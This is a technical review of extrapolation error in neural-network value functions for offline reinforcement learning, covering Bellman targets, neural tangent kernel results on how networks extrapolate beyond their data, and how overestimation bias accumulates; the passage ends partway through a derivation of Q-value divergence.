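# Extrapolation beyond the data in neural-network value functions, and the regularisers used to constrain it

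## Value functions and learning from a fixed dataset

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. At each step, the program observes a *state* $s$ (for a walking robot, the angles and speeds of its joints) and takes an *action* $a$ (a torque at each motor). The environment then returns a number, the *reward* $r$, and moves to the next state $s'$. A *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule that picks the action in each state. The goal of training is to find the policy that collects the most reward over time, where a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-0.99) = 100$.

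A *value function*, or Q-function, predicts that sum. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \;\Big|\; s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$$

Anyone who had the exact Q-function of the best policy could act well by taking the action with the highest value in every state. Learning that function is the hard part, because the sum runs over a future that has not happened yet. The standard way round this uses the fact that everything after the first step is itself a value. An action is worth the reward it brings at once plus the discounted value of what the policy does next:

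$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',\; a' \sim \pi(\cdot|s')}\left[Q^\pi(s',a')\right]$$

This is the Bellman equation. If a problem is small enough for a table with one entry per state-action pair, a learner can start from arbitrary numbers and apply the right-hand side repeatedly until the entries converge to the true values (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020, *Offline Reinforcement Learning*). Joint angles and camera images allow far too many states for a table, so practitioners instead train a neural network $Q_\theta$ with weights $\theta$. The network outputs a value for every possible state-action pair, including pairs for which there is no data.

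### One update of the critic and one of the actor

Most of the methods relevant here train two networks. The *critic* estimates Q. The *actor* is the policy network $\pi_\phi$, which is trained to favour actions for which the critic predicts a high value. Both learn from a store of *transitions*, each recording one step as $(s, a, r, s')$.

A critic update starts by drawing a transition from the store. The reward and the next state in it are facts: they happened. The next action, however, does not come from the store. The actor computes it, as $a' = \pi_\phi(s')$, the action that the current policy would choose in that state. A delayed copy of the critic, the *target network* with weights $\theta'$, supplies a value for it, which gives the *Bellman target*

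$$y = r + \gamma\, Q_{\theta'}(s', a')$$

(If the episode ends at $s'$, the target is $r$ alone.) Gradient descent then moves the critic's prediction for the recorded pair towards $y$ by reducing a squared loss. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, write it as an average over a batch $\mathcal{B}$ of transitions:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|} \sum_{(s,a,r,s') \in \mathcal{B}} \big(r + \gamma\, Q_{\theta'}(s', \pi_\phi(s')) - Q_\theta(s,a)\big)^2$$

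*Bootstrapping* means training a network's prediction towards a target that contains another prediction, made by the same network or a delayed copy of it. The delay is meant to stabilise training. In one common scheme, each update moves the copy's weights only a small fraction of the way towards the critic's.

Suppose, for example, that the recorded reward is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the target network outputs 60 for the actor's next action. The target is $1 + 0.99 \times 60 = 60.4$. If the critic currently predicts 55 for the recorded pair, the update raises that prediction. But if the actor's next action is really worth 40, the correct target is 40.6 and the update should have lowered the prediction. The dataset has no entry that could correct this error, because nobody took that action in the next state.

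An actor update also starts with a state from the store, and it ignores the action recorded there. (The pseudocode in Levine and colleagues carries a comment at this line, with an exclamation mark, warning the programmer not to use the stored actions.) The actor outputs its own action for the state, the critic outputs a value for that action, and gradient ascent changes $\phi$ so that the value rises:

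$$\phi \leftarrow \arg\max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{s \in \mathcal{B}}\left[Q_\theta(s, \pi_\phi(s))\right]$$

This step uses no rewards, so the actor improves only to the extent that the critic is right. When there are only a few possible actions, such as the buttons on a game controller, a learner can drop the actor and put $\max_{a'} Q_{\theta'}(s',a')$ straight into the target. With continuous actions such as torques, that maximum is intractable, so the actor is used to approximate it. In both cases, the target uses an action for which the critic predicts a high value.

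### Learning with and without fresh experience

In *online* learning, the policy gathers its own training data. If the critic's prediction for an action is far too high, the actor shifts towards that action, the robot carries it out and receives a poor reward, and training on the new transition lowers the prediction. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that such errors can help online learning, because they lead the policy into regions it has not explored.

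*Offline* reinforcement learning removes that loop by training the policy entirely on a fixed dataset before it acts in the world. The actor still shifts towards the overrated action, but it never takes that action during training, so it receives no low reward to bring the prediction down.

Fujimoto and colleagues came close to isolating this difference in an experiment on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained two copies of the same actor-critic algorithm side by side for a million steps. Both copies learned from the same stored transitions, but only one controlled the robot. Apart from their starting weights, the only difference was that the other copy's errors never led to new data. The copy that never acted performed much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while those of the acting copy stayed stable.

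Ordinary methods can sometimes work offline. Levine and colleagues cite QT-Opt, a Q-learning system that learned to grasp objects from about 500,000 logged attempts, though further practice on the robots improved it considerably. They also note that unmodified actor-critic training can do very well on data from a policy that acts uniformly at random, because such data include every action. Whether these methods fail therefore depends on what the dataset covers, and most real datasets cover little because the people and controllers that produce them mostly repeat what already works.

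Researchers accept this handicap because trial and error can be dangerous or expensive. A hospital cannot let a half-trained policy try treatments on patients to find out which ones are bad, but it has records of past treatments, with the physicians' decisions as the actions. In robotics the obstacle is usually cost. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OVOGO*, work with large models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Robots in use produce logs of successes, failures and partial successes, and offline learning can reuse those logs many times without a new physical trial for every update. *OVOGO* keeps the policy's own actions out of the Bellman target because overestimates could spread through bootstrapping.

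A simpler approach, *behavioural cloning*, is to imitate the recorded decisions. It needs no value function, but it copies the physician's mistakes too. Offline reinforcement learning aims to improve on the recorded decisions, and Levine and colleagues point out that a policy can only do so by departing from them in some way. The critic therefore has to estimate what would have happened under different decisions, and the dataset provides the weakest check on those estimates.

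### Unseen actions and unseen states

The *behaviour policy*, written $\beta$, is whatever chose the actions in the dataset. It may be a physician, a hand-written controller, an earlier version of the learned policy or a mixture of several. Its *support* in a given state is the set of actions it chooses with probability above zero, or in practice above some negligible level. If $\beta$ turns left at a junction 99 times in 100, a right turn is rare but still inside the support. A policy that always turns right there stays within the support of $\beta$, even though its action distribution is very different.

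An action is *unseen* or *out-of-distribution* in a given state if the dataset never or almost never contains it in that state. Continuous actions almost never repeat exactly, so for them this is a matter of degree and depends on whether the dataset holds similar actions in similar states. An action within the support of $\beta$ can still be missing from the data if $\beta$ rarely takes it and the dataset is small. Fujimoto and colleagues call the error in the values of unseen state-action pairs *extrapolation error*, and warn that a pair's estimate can be arbitrarily bad without enough data near it.

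Unseen states can also cause trouble, but they do so when the finished policy is run, not during training. In training, both $s$ and $s'$ come from the dataset, so the critic never has to produce a value for an unrecorded state. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) make the same point in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, noting that the mismatch during training concerns only actions, although the finished policy may well reach unfamiliar states.

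| Step | Where the state comes from | Where the action comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's prediction $Q_\theta(s,a)$ | dataset | dataset |
| Bellman target $r + \gamma Q_{\theta'}(s',a')$ | dataset | learned policy |
| Actor update | dataset | learned policy |
| Running the finished policy | wherever the policy leads | learned policy |

Unseen states can cause errors even when no value function is involved. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a result from earlier work on imitation. A learner is given the optimal action for every state in the dataset, and errs with probability $\epsilon$ on states like those. Over an episode of $H$ steps, the best possible guarantee on the expected number of mistakes grows with $H^2\epsilon$, because one early mistake can lead the policy to unfamiliar states where it errs at every remaining step. If the learner can instead run its policy and obtain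 correct actions for the states it reaches, the guarantee grows only with $H\epsilon$. For 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the two terms are 1,000 and 1, so the first guarantees nothing, since the policy can't make more than 1,000 mistakes in 1,000 steps.

A method can therefore correct all the errors in the Bellman target by controlling which actions enter it, and still produce a policy that fails when deployed.

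### D4RL and the normalised score

*D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) provides the tasks and datasets on which most offline methods are compared. Each task pairs a fixed dataset, typically of a million steps, with a simulator for testing the finished policy, because real-world logs alone cannot reliably show how a new policy would have fared. In the locomotion tasks (Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d), a simulated body has to move forward. Their datasets differ in the behaviour they record: "random" comes from an untrained policy, "medium" from a policy whose training stopped early, "medium-replay" from all the experience stored while training that policy, and "medium-expert" from a mixture of expert and weaker behaviour. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot with eight joints has to walk to a goal in one of three mazes, for a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. Many of the recorded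 walks lead elsewhere, so a good policy often has to join the first half of one walk to the second half of another, which is called *stitching*. To make tasks comparable, the benchmark converts a policy's total reward into a *normalised score*, $100 \times (\text{score} - \text{random}) / (\text{expert} - \text{random})$, which is 0 for a random policy and 100 for an expert reference policy. For AntMaze the upper reference is an estimate of the maximum possible score, so the normalised score is roughly the percentage of attempts that reach the goal.

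Scores from different versions of the data are hard to compare. The original D4RL datasets depend on simulator software that nobody maintains any more. In *Minari*, Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) regenerated them on current software, though they still call D4RL the default benchmark. Behavioural cloning scores higher on the new AntMaze data than on the old, especially in the large mazes. Younis and colleagues also built separate locomotion datasets with stronger experts, so a score of 100 on those represents a higher return than in D4RL. They report the best checkpoint of each training run, which overstates the final performance of any method that diverges late in training.

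### Remedies and disputes

Researchers have proposed five remedies for the unchecked term in the Bellman target. Kumar and colleagues add a conservative penalty that lowers the critic's predictions for actions missing from the dataset. Fujimoto and colleagues keep the learned policy close to the recorded actions, and later methods train the critic only on those actions. Other methods train an ensemble of critics on the same data and lower an action's value where their predictions disagree. Smoothness constraints limit how fast a prediction can change as the action moves away from a recorded one. Normalisation, chiefly layer normalisation, rescales the activations inside the critic, which limits its output far from the data.

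Researchers disagree about two questions that concern all of these methods. The first is how much performance a method loses by avoiding untried actions, since it also misses the good ones. The second is whether errors in the value function are the main limit on offline learning, or whether other problems, such as the unfamiliar states a policy reaches once it runs, reduce performance more.

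## What neural networks predict outside their training data

A critic has to assign values to actions that nobody recorded. A small example shows where such values come from. Take a single state and an action $a$ between 0 and 1, with the true value

$$Q(a) = 1 - (a - 0.5)^2$$

The best action is 0.5, which is worth 1. The dataset contains only actions from 0 to 0.4, whose values climb from 0.75 to 0.99. If the recorded values are exact and plentiful and there is no bootstrapping, the gap in the data is the only difficulty left. A network trained on this dataset can be almost perfect between 0 and 0.4 and still predict a value at $a = 1$ that is quite different from the true value of 0.75.

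### Why networks fit well between data points

Many critics are *multilayer perceptrons* (MLPs), stacks of layers in which every unit takes all the outputs of the layer below as its inputs. The most common unit, the *ReLU*, computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Plotted against a single input, its output is flat on one side of a bend and slopes on the other. The output of a network of these units, plotted the same way, is therefore a chain of straight segments, and training determines where the bends fall and how steep the segments are.

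Such a chain can follow a smooth curve closely. A segment of width $h$ that joins two points on a curve $f$ differs from it by at most $h^2 \max|f''|/8$. The curve in the example has $|f''| = 2$, so segments 0.1 wide give an error of at most 0.0025, and halving the width quarters that bound. Trained networks do worse than the best possible chain. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted $x^2$ with small networks whose largest errors were 1.3 to 14.9 times the theoretical minimum for their number of segments.

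More data helps mainly by improving the placement of the bends. In another experiment, Rocha and colleagues kept the network at 12 hidden units and increased the training points from 5 to 150. The error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, although the number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12.

### Why the loss leaves the rest open

The training loss sums the errors only at recorded points, so any function that equals $Q$ from 0 to 0.4 has a loss of zero, whatever its value at 1. For example, adding $c \cdot \max(0, a - 0.4)$, the output of a single ReLU unit, to $Q$ does not change the prediction at any recorded action, but it moves the prediction at $a = 1$ by $0.6c$. With $c = 10$ the prediction there is 6.75, and with $c = -10$ it is −5.25. More examples between 0 and 0.4 would not help distinguish either function from $Q$, because all three are equal in that range.

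*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) states the general point that infinitely many processes match on a finite training window, to any tolerance, and differ arbitrarily outside it. Its example compares the sine function with a Taylor polynomial between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. The degree-nine polynomial stays within 0.01 of the sine on that window, but at $2\pi$ it is about 11.9, while the sine is 0.

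A trained network's prediction at $a = 1$ must therefore come from its architecture, its initial weights and the path that gradient descent takes. These favour some functions over others, which makes it possible to draw conclusions about extrapolation.

### What counts as outside the data

It is obvious what "outside the data" means when a network has one input, but with many inputs the usual definition relies on the *convex hull* of the data, which is the set of all weighted averages of the data points. For points in a plane, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A prediction counts as interpolation if its input is inside the hull and as extrapolation if its input is outside.

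Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that by this definition current networks almost never interpolate. They start from a 1988 theorem of Bárány and Füredi about points drawn uniformly from a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull of $N$ earlier ones tends to 1 if $N$ exceeds $2^{d/2}/d$, and to 0 if $N$ is smaller. For $d = 100$ the threshold is about 11 trillion points. The geometric reason, already given in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), is that high-dimensional volume concentrates near the boundary. In 100 dimensions, 63% of a ball's volume lies in the outermost 1% of its radius.

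Even when data vary in only a few ways, the number of samples needed for their convex hull to contain new points can grow exponentially with the dimension of the surrounding space. Balestriero and colleagues found this with points from a one-dimensional curve that winds through a larger space. The number of samples needed depended on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains all the data. When they confined the data to a flat subspace of four dimensions, enlarging the surrounding space made no difference. For photographs, the share of test images inside the hull of the training images also fell exponentially with the number of pixels considered. The same happened with the features that a trained image network computes. With 10 randomly chosen features, 90% of ImageNet test images fell inside the hull, and with 30 only 1% did.

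Since networks do well on those test sets, Balestriero and colleagues conclude that leaving the hull is no sign of failure. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes the measurement on features, reporting that in the last hidden layer of typical networks most test samples do lie inside the hull. But Bonnasse-Gahot also found that hull membership is the wrong criterion, because measures of closeness to the training data track accuracy better. (Learning theorists also speak of an "interpolation regime", by which they mean zero training loss. That describes the fit at the training points and has no bearing on where a new input lies.)

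For a critic, extrapolation is also more usefully defined by distance from the training data than by whether a point lies outside the data's convex hull. If a car's log contains only sharp left and sharp right turns around an obstacle, driving straight ahead is inside the hull because it is the average of the two, but the log has no example of it and the car would hit the obstacle.

### How training at one input moves predictions at others

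A network has one set of weights for all inputs, so an update at one input changes its predictions elsewhere. The *neural tangent kernel* (NTK) measures by how much. For a network $f_\theta$ it is the inner product of the parameter gradients at two inputs:

$$k(x, x') = \big\langle \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x),\; \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x') \big\rangle$$

Consider one gradient step on the squared loss $\tfrac12 (f_\theta(x') - y)^2$ with step size $\eta$. The step changes the weights by $\eta\,(y - f_\theta(x'))\,\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x')$. To first order, the prediction at any other input $x$ then changes by

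$$\Delta f_\theta(x) \approx \eta\; k(x, x')\,\big(y - f_\theta(x')\big)$$

If the kernel is zero, training at $x'$ leaves $x$ alone. If it is large, the prediction at $x$ follows the one at $x'$, whether or not it should. The simplest case is the straight line $f(a) = wa + b$, whose gradients are $(a, 1)$ and whose kernel is $k(a, a') = aa' + 1$. A step that raises the prediction at $a = 0.4$ by 0.1 raises the one at $a = 1$ by $0.1 \times 1.4/1.16 \approx 0.12$. So the unseen action moves further than the recorded one that caused the change. (Layer normalisation limits how the kernel grows with distance, which is part of the argument for using it.)

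The kernel generally changes with the weights, but it stays constant in an idealised limit called the *NTK regime*, in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights and is trained in infinitesimally small steps. The trained network's prediction at a new input then has a closed form that depends only on the training data and the kernel values between that input and each training input, so theorists can work it out for any input.

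*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) uses a related kernel to explain why networks fail on unfamiliar inputs. Predictions should go wrong where the gradient at the new input points in directions that the gradients at the training inputs do not cover. Tests of a network trained on handwritten digits and given printed ones supported this explanation. The network recognised seven of the ten digits relatively well and the other three poorly, and accuracy was higher where the gradients for training and test digits were more alike.

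### Straight lines along rays from the origin

The sharpest result on extrapolation comes from Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*. It concerns a two-layer ReLU network trained with squared loss in the NTK regime. Pick any direction $v$ and move outward from the origin to the point $tv$. Taking a further step of length $h$ changes the prediction by an amount that becomes proportional to $h$:

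$$f(tv + hv) - f(tv) \;\to\; \beta_v\, h \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

The final slope $\beta_v$ depends on the training data and the direction. The network's slope converges to $\beta_v$ at rate $O(1/t)$, so reducing the gap to a tenth requires going roughly ten times further out.

The proof uses the fact that in the NTK regime the trained network is a weighted sum of infinitely many fixed features. Each feature has a random direction $w$ and is active when $w \cdot (x, 1) \geq 0$, where the appended 1 stands for the bias. While active, it is linear in the input, so the prediction can bend only where features switch on or off. Far along a ray, the angle between $(tv, 1)$ and $(tv, 0)$ is small. It equals $\arctan(C/t)$ for some constant $C$, so only a share of the features of order $1/t$ has yet to reach its final state. A feature that switches at $t$ jumps by an amount proportional to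 $t$, but the share that switches between $t$ and $t + h$ is of order $h/(t(t+h))$, which shrinks fast enough to outweigh the larger jumps. The features that remain active are linear along the ray, so their sum is too.

Any finite ReLU network becomes linear far enough out in any direction, because it has finitely many bends. The theorem also gives a rate, and experiments suggest that real networks become nearly linear close to the training data. Xu and colleagues trained networks of two or four layers on more than 2,000 combinations of dataset and training settings. For each combination, they followed 5,000 random directions outward from the edge of the training region, over a distance ten times its range, and fitted a straight line to the predictions. In more than 96% of cases, $R^2$, the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was above 0.99. (The main text has "always"; the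 96% figure is in the appendix.) This test is less strict for a critic than it looks. Actions usually have hard limits, so only the first stretch beyond the data matters, and a curve confined to that stretch would barely lower an $R^2$ computed over the whole distance.

Experiments confirm that networks that continue in straight lines fail on curved targets. Xu and colleagues trained networks on inputs at most 1 from the origin in each dimension and tested them as far out as 10. The networks failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root targets. With suitable settings, they succeeded on the sum of absolute values, which is linear along every ray from the origin. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) reports a mean squared error of 1.172 for a standard network extrapolating a sine. A constant prediction of 0 would have had a lower error, since a squared sine never exceeds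 1. On the hyperbolic tangent, which levels off, the error was only 0.0018.

Even when the target is linear, a ReLU network extrapolates correctly only if the training data cover enough directions. Xu and colleagues prove that, in the NTK regime, the network recovers a linear function of $d$ inputs exactly from $2d$ examples, namely $d$ mutually perpendicular vectors and their opposites. With randomly sampled data, it converges to the right function as the dataset grows, provided that the region the data come from includes a connected part with points in every direction from the origin. Ordinary linear regression needs less coverage because a linear model has the same slope on both sides of the origin, whereas a ReLU network can have a different slope on each. When Xu and colleagues fixed one input at 0.1, or allowed only positive values for some inputs, the errors outside the training data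 became much larger. Offline datasets often have such gaps. For example, if the controller that collected the data only ever pushed a joint one way, the dataset has no examples of pushes the other way.

### The example worked through

The value function in the example is quadratic, so it is a target on which ReLU networks fail. Its slope at the edge of the data, $a = 0.4$, is $-2(0.4 - 0.5) = 0.2$. If the network continues with that slope, it predicts

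$$0.99 + 0.2 \times (1 - 0.4) = 1.11$$

at $a = 1$, where the truth is 0.75. The error at any action beyond 0.4 is $(a - 0.4)^2$, so it is only 0.01 at the best action, 0.5, and reaches 0.36 at the far end. The predicted value of 1.11 is higher than anything the state can yield. A policy that trusts the critic picks $a = 1$ and gets 0.75, the same as for the worst action in the dataset. With bootstrapping, the excess can also enter later training targets and grow.

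Continuing the boundary slope is an assumption, because the theorem guarantees a straight line far out but does not determine which one. If the network's last segment joins the points at 0.3 and 0.4, its slope is 0.3 and the prediction at $a = 1$ becomes 1.17. A correct prediction would need a slope of −0.4, but the value is still rising at every recorded action, so the data contain no sign of a fall. A real critic also takes the state as input. Varying the action with the state fixed traces a line that generally misses the origin, so the theorem does not cover that case directly, although a ReLU network's predictions still form straight segments along that line.

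A straight-line continuation can also underestimate. Rocha and colleagues describe a ReLU network trained on $x^2$ between −3 and 3. If the network continues at the boundary slope of 6, it predicts 27 at $x = 6$, where the true value is 36. The line overestimates when the true curve bends down beyond the data, as a value function must to pass its peak at the best action.

### Other activations, and data far from the origin

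Many newer networks replace ReLU with smoother units, and the theorem does not automatically carry over to them. The transformer networks in language models commonly use *GELU*, which multiplies its input $x$ by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. A single GELU unit approaches zero for large negative inputs and grows almost linearly for large positive ones.

Rocha and colleagues found that the network's prediction usually grows on both sides of the data. They trained a network with 64 GELU units on $x^2$ between −3 and 3. The 34 units with positive input weights grew to the right, and the 30 with negative weights grew to the left. Far out, the network's slopes were 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. Of 15 networks of various widths, 14 diverged on both sides, and the exception had ended training with only positive input weights. Bounded units keep the prediction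 finite but do not make it accurate. With sigmoid units, which level off on both sides, the network flattened out at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the target at the edge of the data was 9.

The linear theorem also doesn't cover a gap in the data around the origin. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, considers the reverse case, in which all the training data lie very far away in one direction and the new input is near the origin. For the same kind of network in the same regime, Kim proves that the prediction there becomes quadratic, meaning that all derivatives above the second vanish. Near the origin the bias is no longer negligible compared with the input, so a small movement still switches features on and off. The result probably has limited relevance to critics, because it requires data whose distance from the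 origin tends to infinity, and actions are usually bounded.

### Reversion to a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a very different pattern in image and text networks. As inputs became less like the training data, the predictions drew together and approached a single constant. It was close to the *optimal constant solution*, the best prediction for a network that ignores its input:

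$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

The constant prediction that minimises training loss is the average label for squared loss, and the frequency of each class for a classifier trained with cross-entropy. Kang and colleagues observed predictions moving towards this constant on unfamiliar inputs across eight datasets and three loss functions, in both convolutional networks and transformers. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a small classifier to distinguish it from the training set. The better this classifier did, the closer the main network's predictions were to the constant. Networks trained to predict a variance as well as a mean predicted a larger variance as inputs became less familiar, which matches the constant solution and shows that outputs don't simply shrink. The pattern has exceptions, including adversarial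 inputs, which are deliberately altered to fool the network.

Kang and colleagues trace the effect to the network's internal features. The weight matrices amplify only a few directions, and the features of training inputs align with them. The features of unfamiliar inputs align less closely, so the signal weakens from layer to layer until the biases dominate the output. In the networks they examined, the biases alone produced an output close to the optimal constant.

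In the running example, with recorded actions spread evenly from 0 to 0.4, the average label is about 0.90. A network that reverted fully to this average at $a = 1$ would predict a value 0.15 too high. But that prediction would be below the 0.99 of the best recorded action, so a policy trained on it would not be pushed towards the unseen action. Rocha and colleagues consider reversion in some respects more dangerous than a diverging line, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible constant. For a critic, the diverging line is more dangerous, because the actor is trained to choose actions with high predictions.

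The two findings are compatible. Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference to architecture and input. A classifier's output probabilities cannot diverge, normalisation layers bound the activations, and for distant inputs in high dimensions the output tends to depend on little but the bias. They expect predictions to diverge in regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation. The loss determines which constant the predictions approach, but does not by itself determine whether they revert or diverge, since Kang and colleagues also saw reversion with squared loss.

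The tests also move inputs away from the training data in different ways. Xu and colleagues enlarge the input without limit along a fixed direction. Kang and colleagues rotate images, add noise or change the style, which alters the input's direction far more than its size. Their theoretical analysis covers ReLU networks without biases and inputs of length 1 or less. Doubling the input to such a network exactly doubles the output, so the output can be small in an unfamiliar direction and still grow linearly along every ray from the origin on which it is not zero.

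A typical critic for a simulated robot resembles the networks that diverge, as it is an MLP without normalisation, trained with squared loss, that maps a few dozen numbers to one unbounded value. Reversion is more plausible for critics that take camera images as input, but Kang and colleagues left Q-learning to future work. In their closest experiment, a network predicted the reward for assigning each possible label to an image or declining to answer. A right label earned +1, a wrong one −4 and declining 0. With ten classes, the average reward for naming any given label is −3.5, so a network that reverts to the average would favour declining, and the network did decline more often as the images became noisier. The images were unfamiliar, but every action had appeared in training. During its training, an offline critic must instead estimate values for unseen actions in recorded states, and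 even a critic that takes images as input usually receives the action as a short list of numbers.

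## How a wrong guess about an unseen action becomes a growing overestimate

A critic can overestimate or underestimate the value of an unseen action. These errors don't cancel out, because the Bellman target uses an action that the critic rates highly, and overestimated actions are the most likely to be chosen. The overestimate then enters the training targets and accumulates from step to step. In a neural network, training on these targets can also raise the predictions that produced them, in which case the values grow without limit.

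### The maximum of noisy predictions

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, write each prediction as the true value plus an error that averages zero:

$$\hat Q(s',a) = Q(s',a) + Y_a, \qquad \mathbb{E}[Y_a] = 0$$

The largest prediction is then too high on average, even though each action's prediction is unbiased. If ten actions are all worth exactly 0 and each prediction has an independent standard normal error, the largest prediction averages about 1.54. With two actions the average is 0.56, and with a hundred it is 2.51.

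The general reason is Jensen's inequality. For a convex function, the average of the outputs is at least as large as the output at the average input. The maximum is a convex function of the predictions, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a \hat Q(s',a)\big] \;\geq\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[\hat Q(s',a)\big] = \max_a Q(s',a)$$

Thrun and Schwartz worked out the size of the gap for independent errors spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. If all $n$ actions have the same true value, the maximum is too high by

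$$c = \varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

on average, which adds $\gamma c$ to the Bellman target. Equal values are the worst case. If one action is better than all the others by more than $2\varepsilon$, the errors can't change which prediction is highest, and the bias disappears. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected a bias close to $c$ in fine-grained navigation, where many movements lead to about equally good places, and a bias close to zero in games with few good moves. Robot torques are more like navigation, since a slightly different torque usually has a slightly different value. On the other hand, a network's errors at similar actions tend to be similar too, and an error shared by all the actions shifts the maximum without any selection effect.

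Offline data make selection worse because the errors are not all the same size. Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning*, point out that errors may vary far more at actions the dataset hardly covers, and that the overestimate grows with this variance. Suppose nine of the ten worthless actions are well recorded, with errors of standard deviation 0.1, and the tenth is unseen, with a standard deviation of 1. If all ten had the smaller errors, the expected maximum would be 0.15. The unseen action raises it to about 0.48. It has the highest prediction in about 44% of cases, and in those cases its predicted value averages about 0.9.

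The maximum also selects errors that are systematic rather than random, such as those a network makes when it continues a rising trend in a straight line beyond the data.

### How the bias accumulates

Suppose the maximum in the next state is too high by $b$. Training on that target makes the prediction for the recorded pair too high by $\gamma b$. This pair may in turn supply the next value for an earlier step, whose target then contains the inherited excess as well as a fresh $b$. If $B_k$ is the bias after $k$ rounds of updates,

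$$B_{k+1} = \gamma\,(B_k + b) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad B_k \to \frac{\gamma b}{1-\gamma}$$

With $b = 1.54$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bias is 1.5 after one round, 15 after ten and 97 after a hundred, even though all the true values are 0. It levels off at about 152. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it would level off at about 14.

This calculation assumes that the same bias recurs at every backup, which requires equally good actions and equally large errors in every state, and an episode that never ends. Most tasks are less extreme because one action is clearly best in some states and episodes do end. The last target in an episode contains no prediction, so it adds no bias to earlier estimates.

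An excess shared by all actions in a state doesn't affect which one the policy chooses. Accumulation can affect the choice, because predictions further from the end of a task contain more of the excess. Thrun and Schwartz consider a robot that earns a reward of 1 on reaching a goal and nothing before. The action that reaches the goal is worth 1, and the one before it should be worth $\gamma$. If the learner overestimates by $c$ at each step, it computes $\gamma(1+c)$ instead, which exceeds 1 when

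$$\gamma > \frac{1}{1+c}$$

Predicted values then rise with distance from the goal, so following them does not lead a policy toward it. With five actions and errors of up to 0.1, $c$ is about 0.067 and the limit on $\gamma$ is 0.9375. Long paths need much more accurate predictions. Even if every later value on a 60-step path is correct, an overestimate at the first step can put the values in the wrong order unless the errors stay below about 0.0094.

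Thrun and Schwartz tested this on a simulated robot that had to get past an obstacle to reach a goal. Their most successful approximator, which stored past examples and interpolated between them, failed completely at a discount factor of 0.98. One of their neural networks, with a linear output unit, often overestimated values by 10 or more, although no correct value in the task can be above 1.

Double Q-learning reduces the selection effect by choosing the action with one set of estimates and evaluating it with another. An action then causes an overestimate mainly when both estimates of its value are too high, which happens easily if two networks learn from the same data and extrapolate in the same way. *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025), a study of deep versions of the method, still describes overestimation as pervasive in reinforcement learning.

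With a fixed $b$, the accumulated bias can be large but stays finite. Fakoor and colleagues describe how $b$ itself can grow. Inflated targets raise the predictions for recorded actions. The same weights also produce the predictions for unseen actions, so those rise too, and there are no data to correct them. This makes the next round of targets even higher.

### When the target moves faster than the prediction

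Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, turn this loop into an equation using the neural tangent kernel. Let $X$ be the list of recorded state-action pairs, and let $X^*$ be the list of pairs that enter their targets, each made of a recorded next state and the action with the highest prediction there. Let $G(X^*,X)$ be the matrix of kernel values between the two lists. The vector $u$ collects the gaps between predictions and targets:

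$$u_t = f_{\theta_t}(X) - \big(r + \gamma f_{\theta_t}(X^*)\big)$$

A gradient step of size $\eta$ on $\tfrac12\|u\|^2$ treats the targets as fixed numbers. To first order, it changes the predictions by

$$\Delta f(X) = -\eta\,G(X,X)\,u_t, \qquad \Delta f(X^*) = -\eta\,G(X^*,X)\,u_t$$

The change at $X$ is the purpose of the update. The change at $X^*$ is a side effect of sharing weights, and it moves the targets. Putting both into the definition of $u$ gives

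$$u_{t+1} = (I + \eta A)\,u_t, \qquad A = \gamma\,G(X^*,X) - G(X,X)$$

The derivation assumes that the step size is very small and that the highest-rated actions stay the same from one step to the next.

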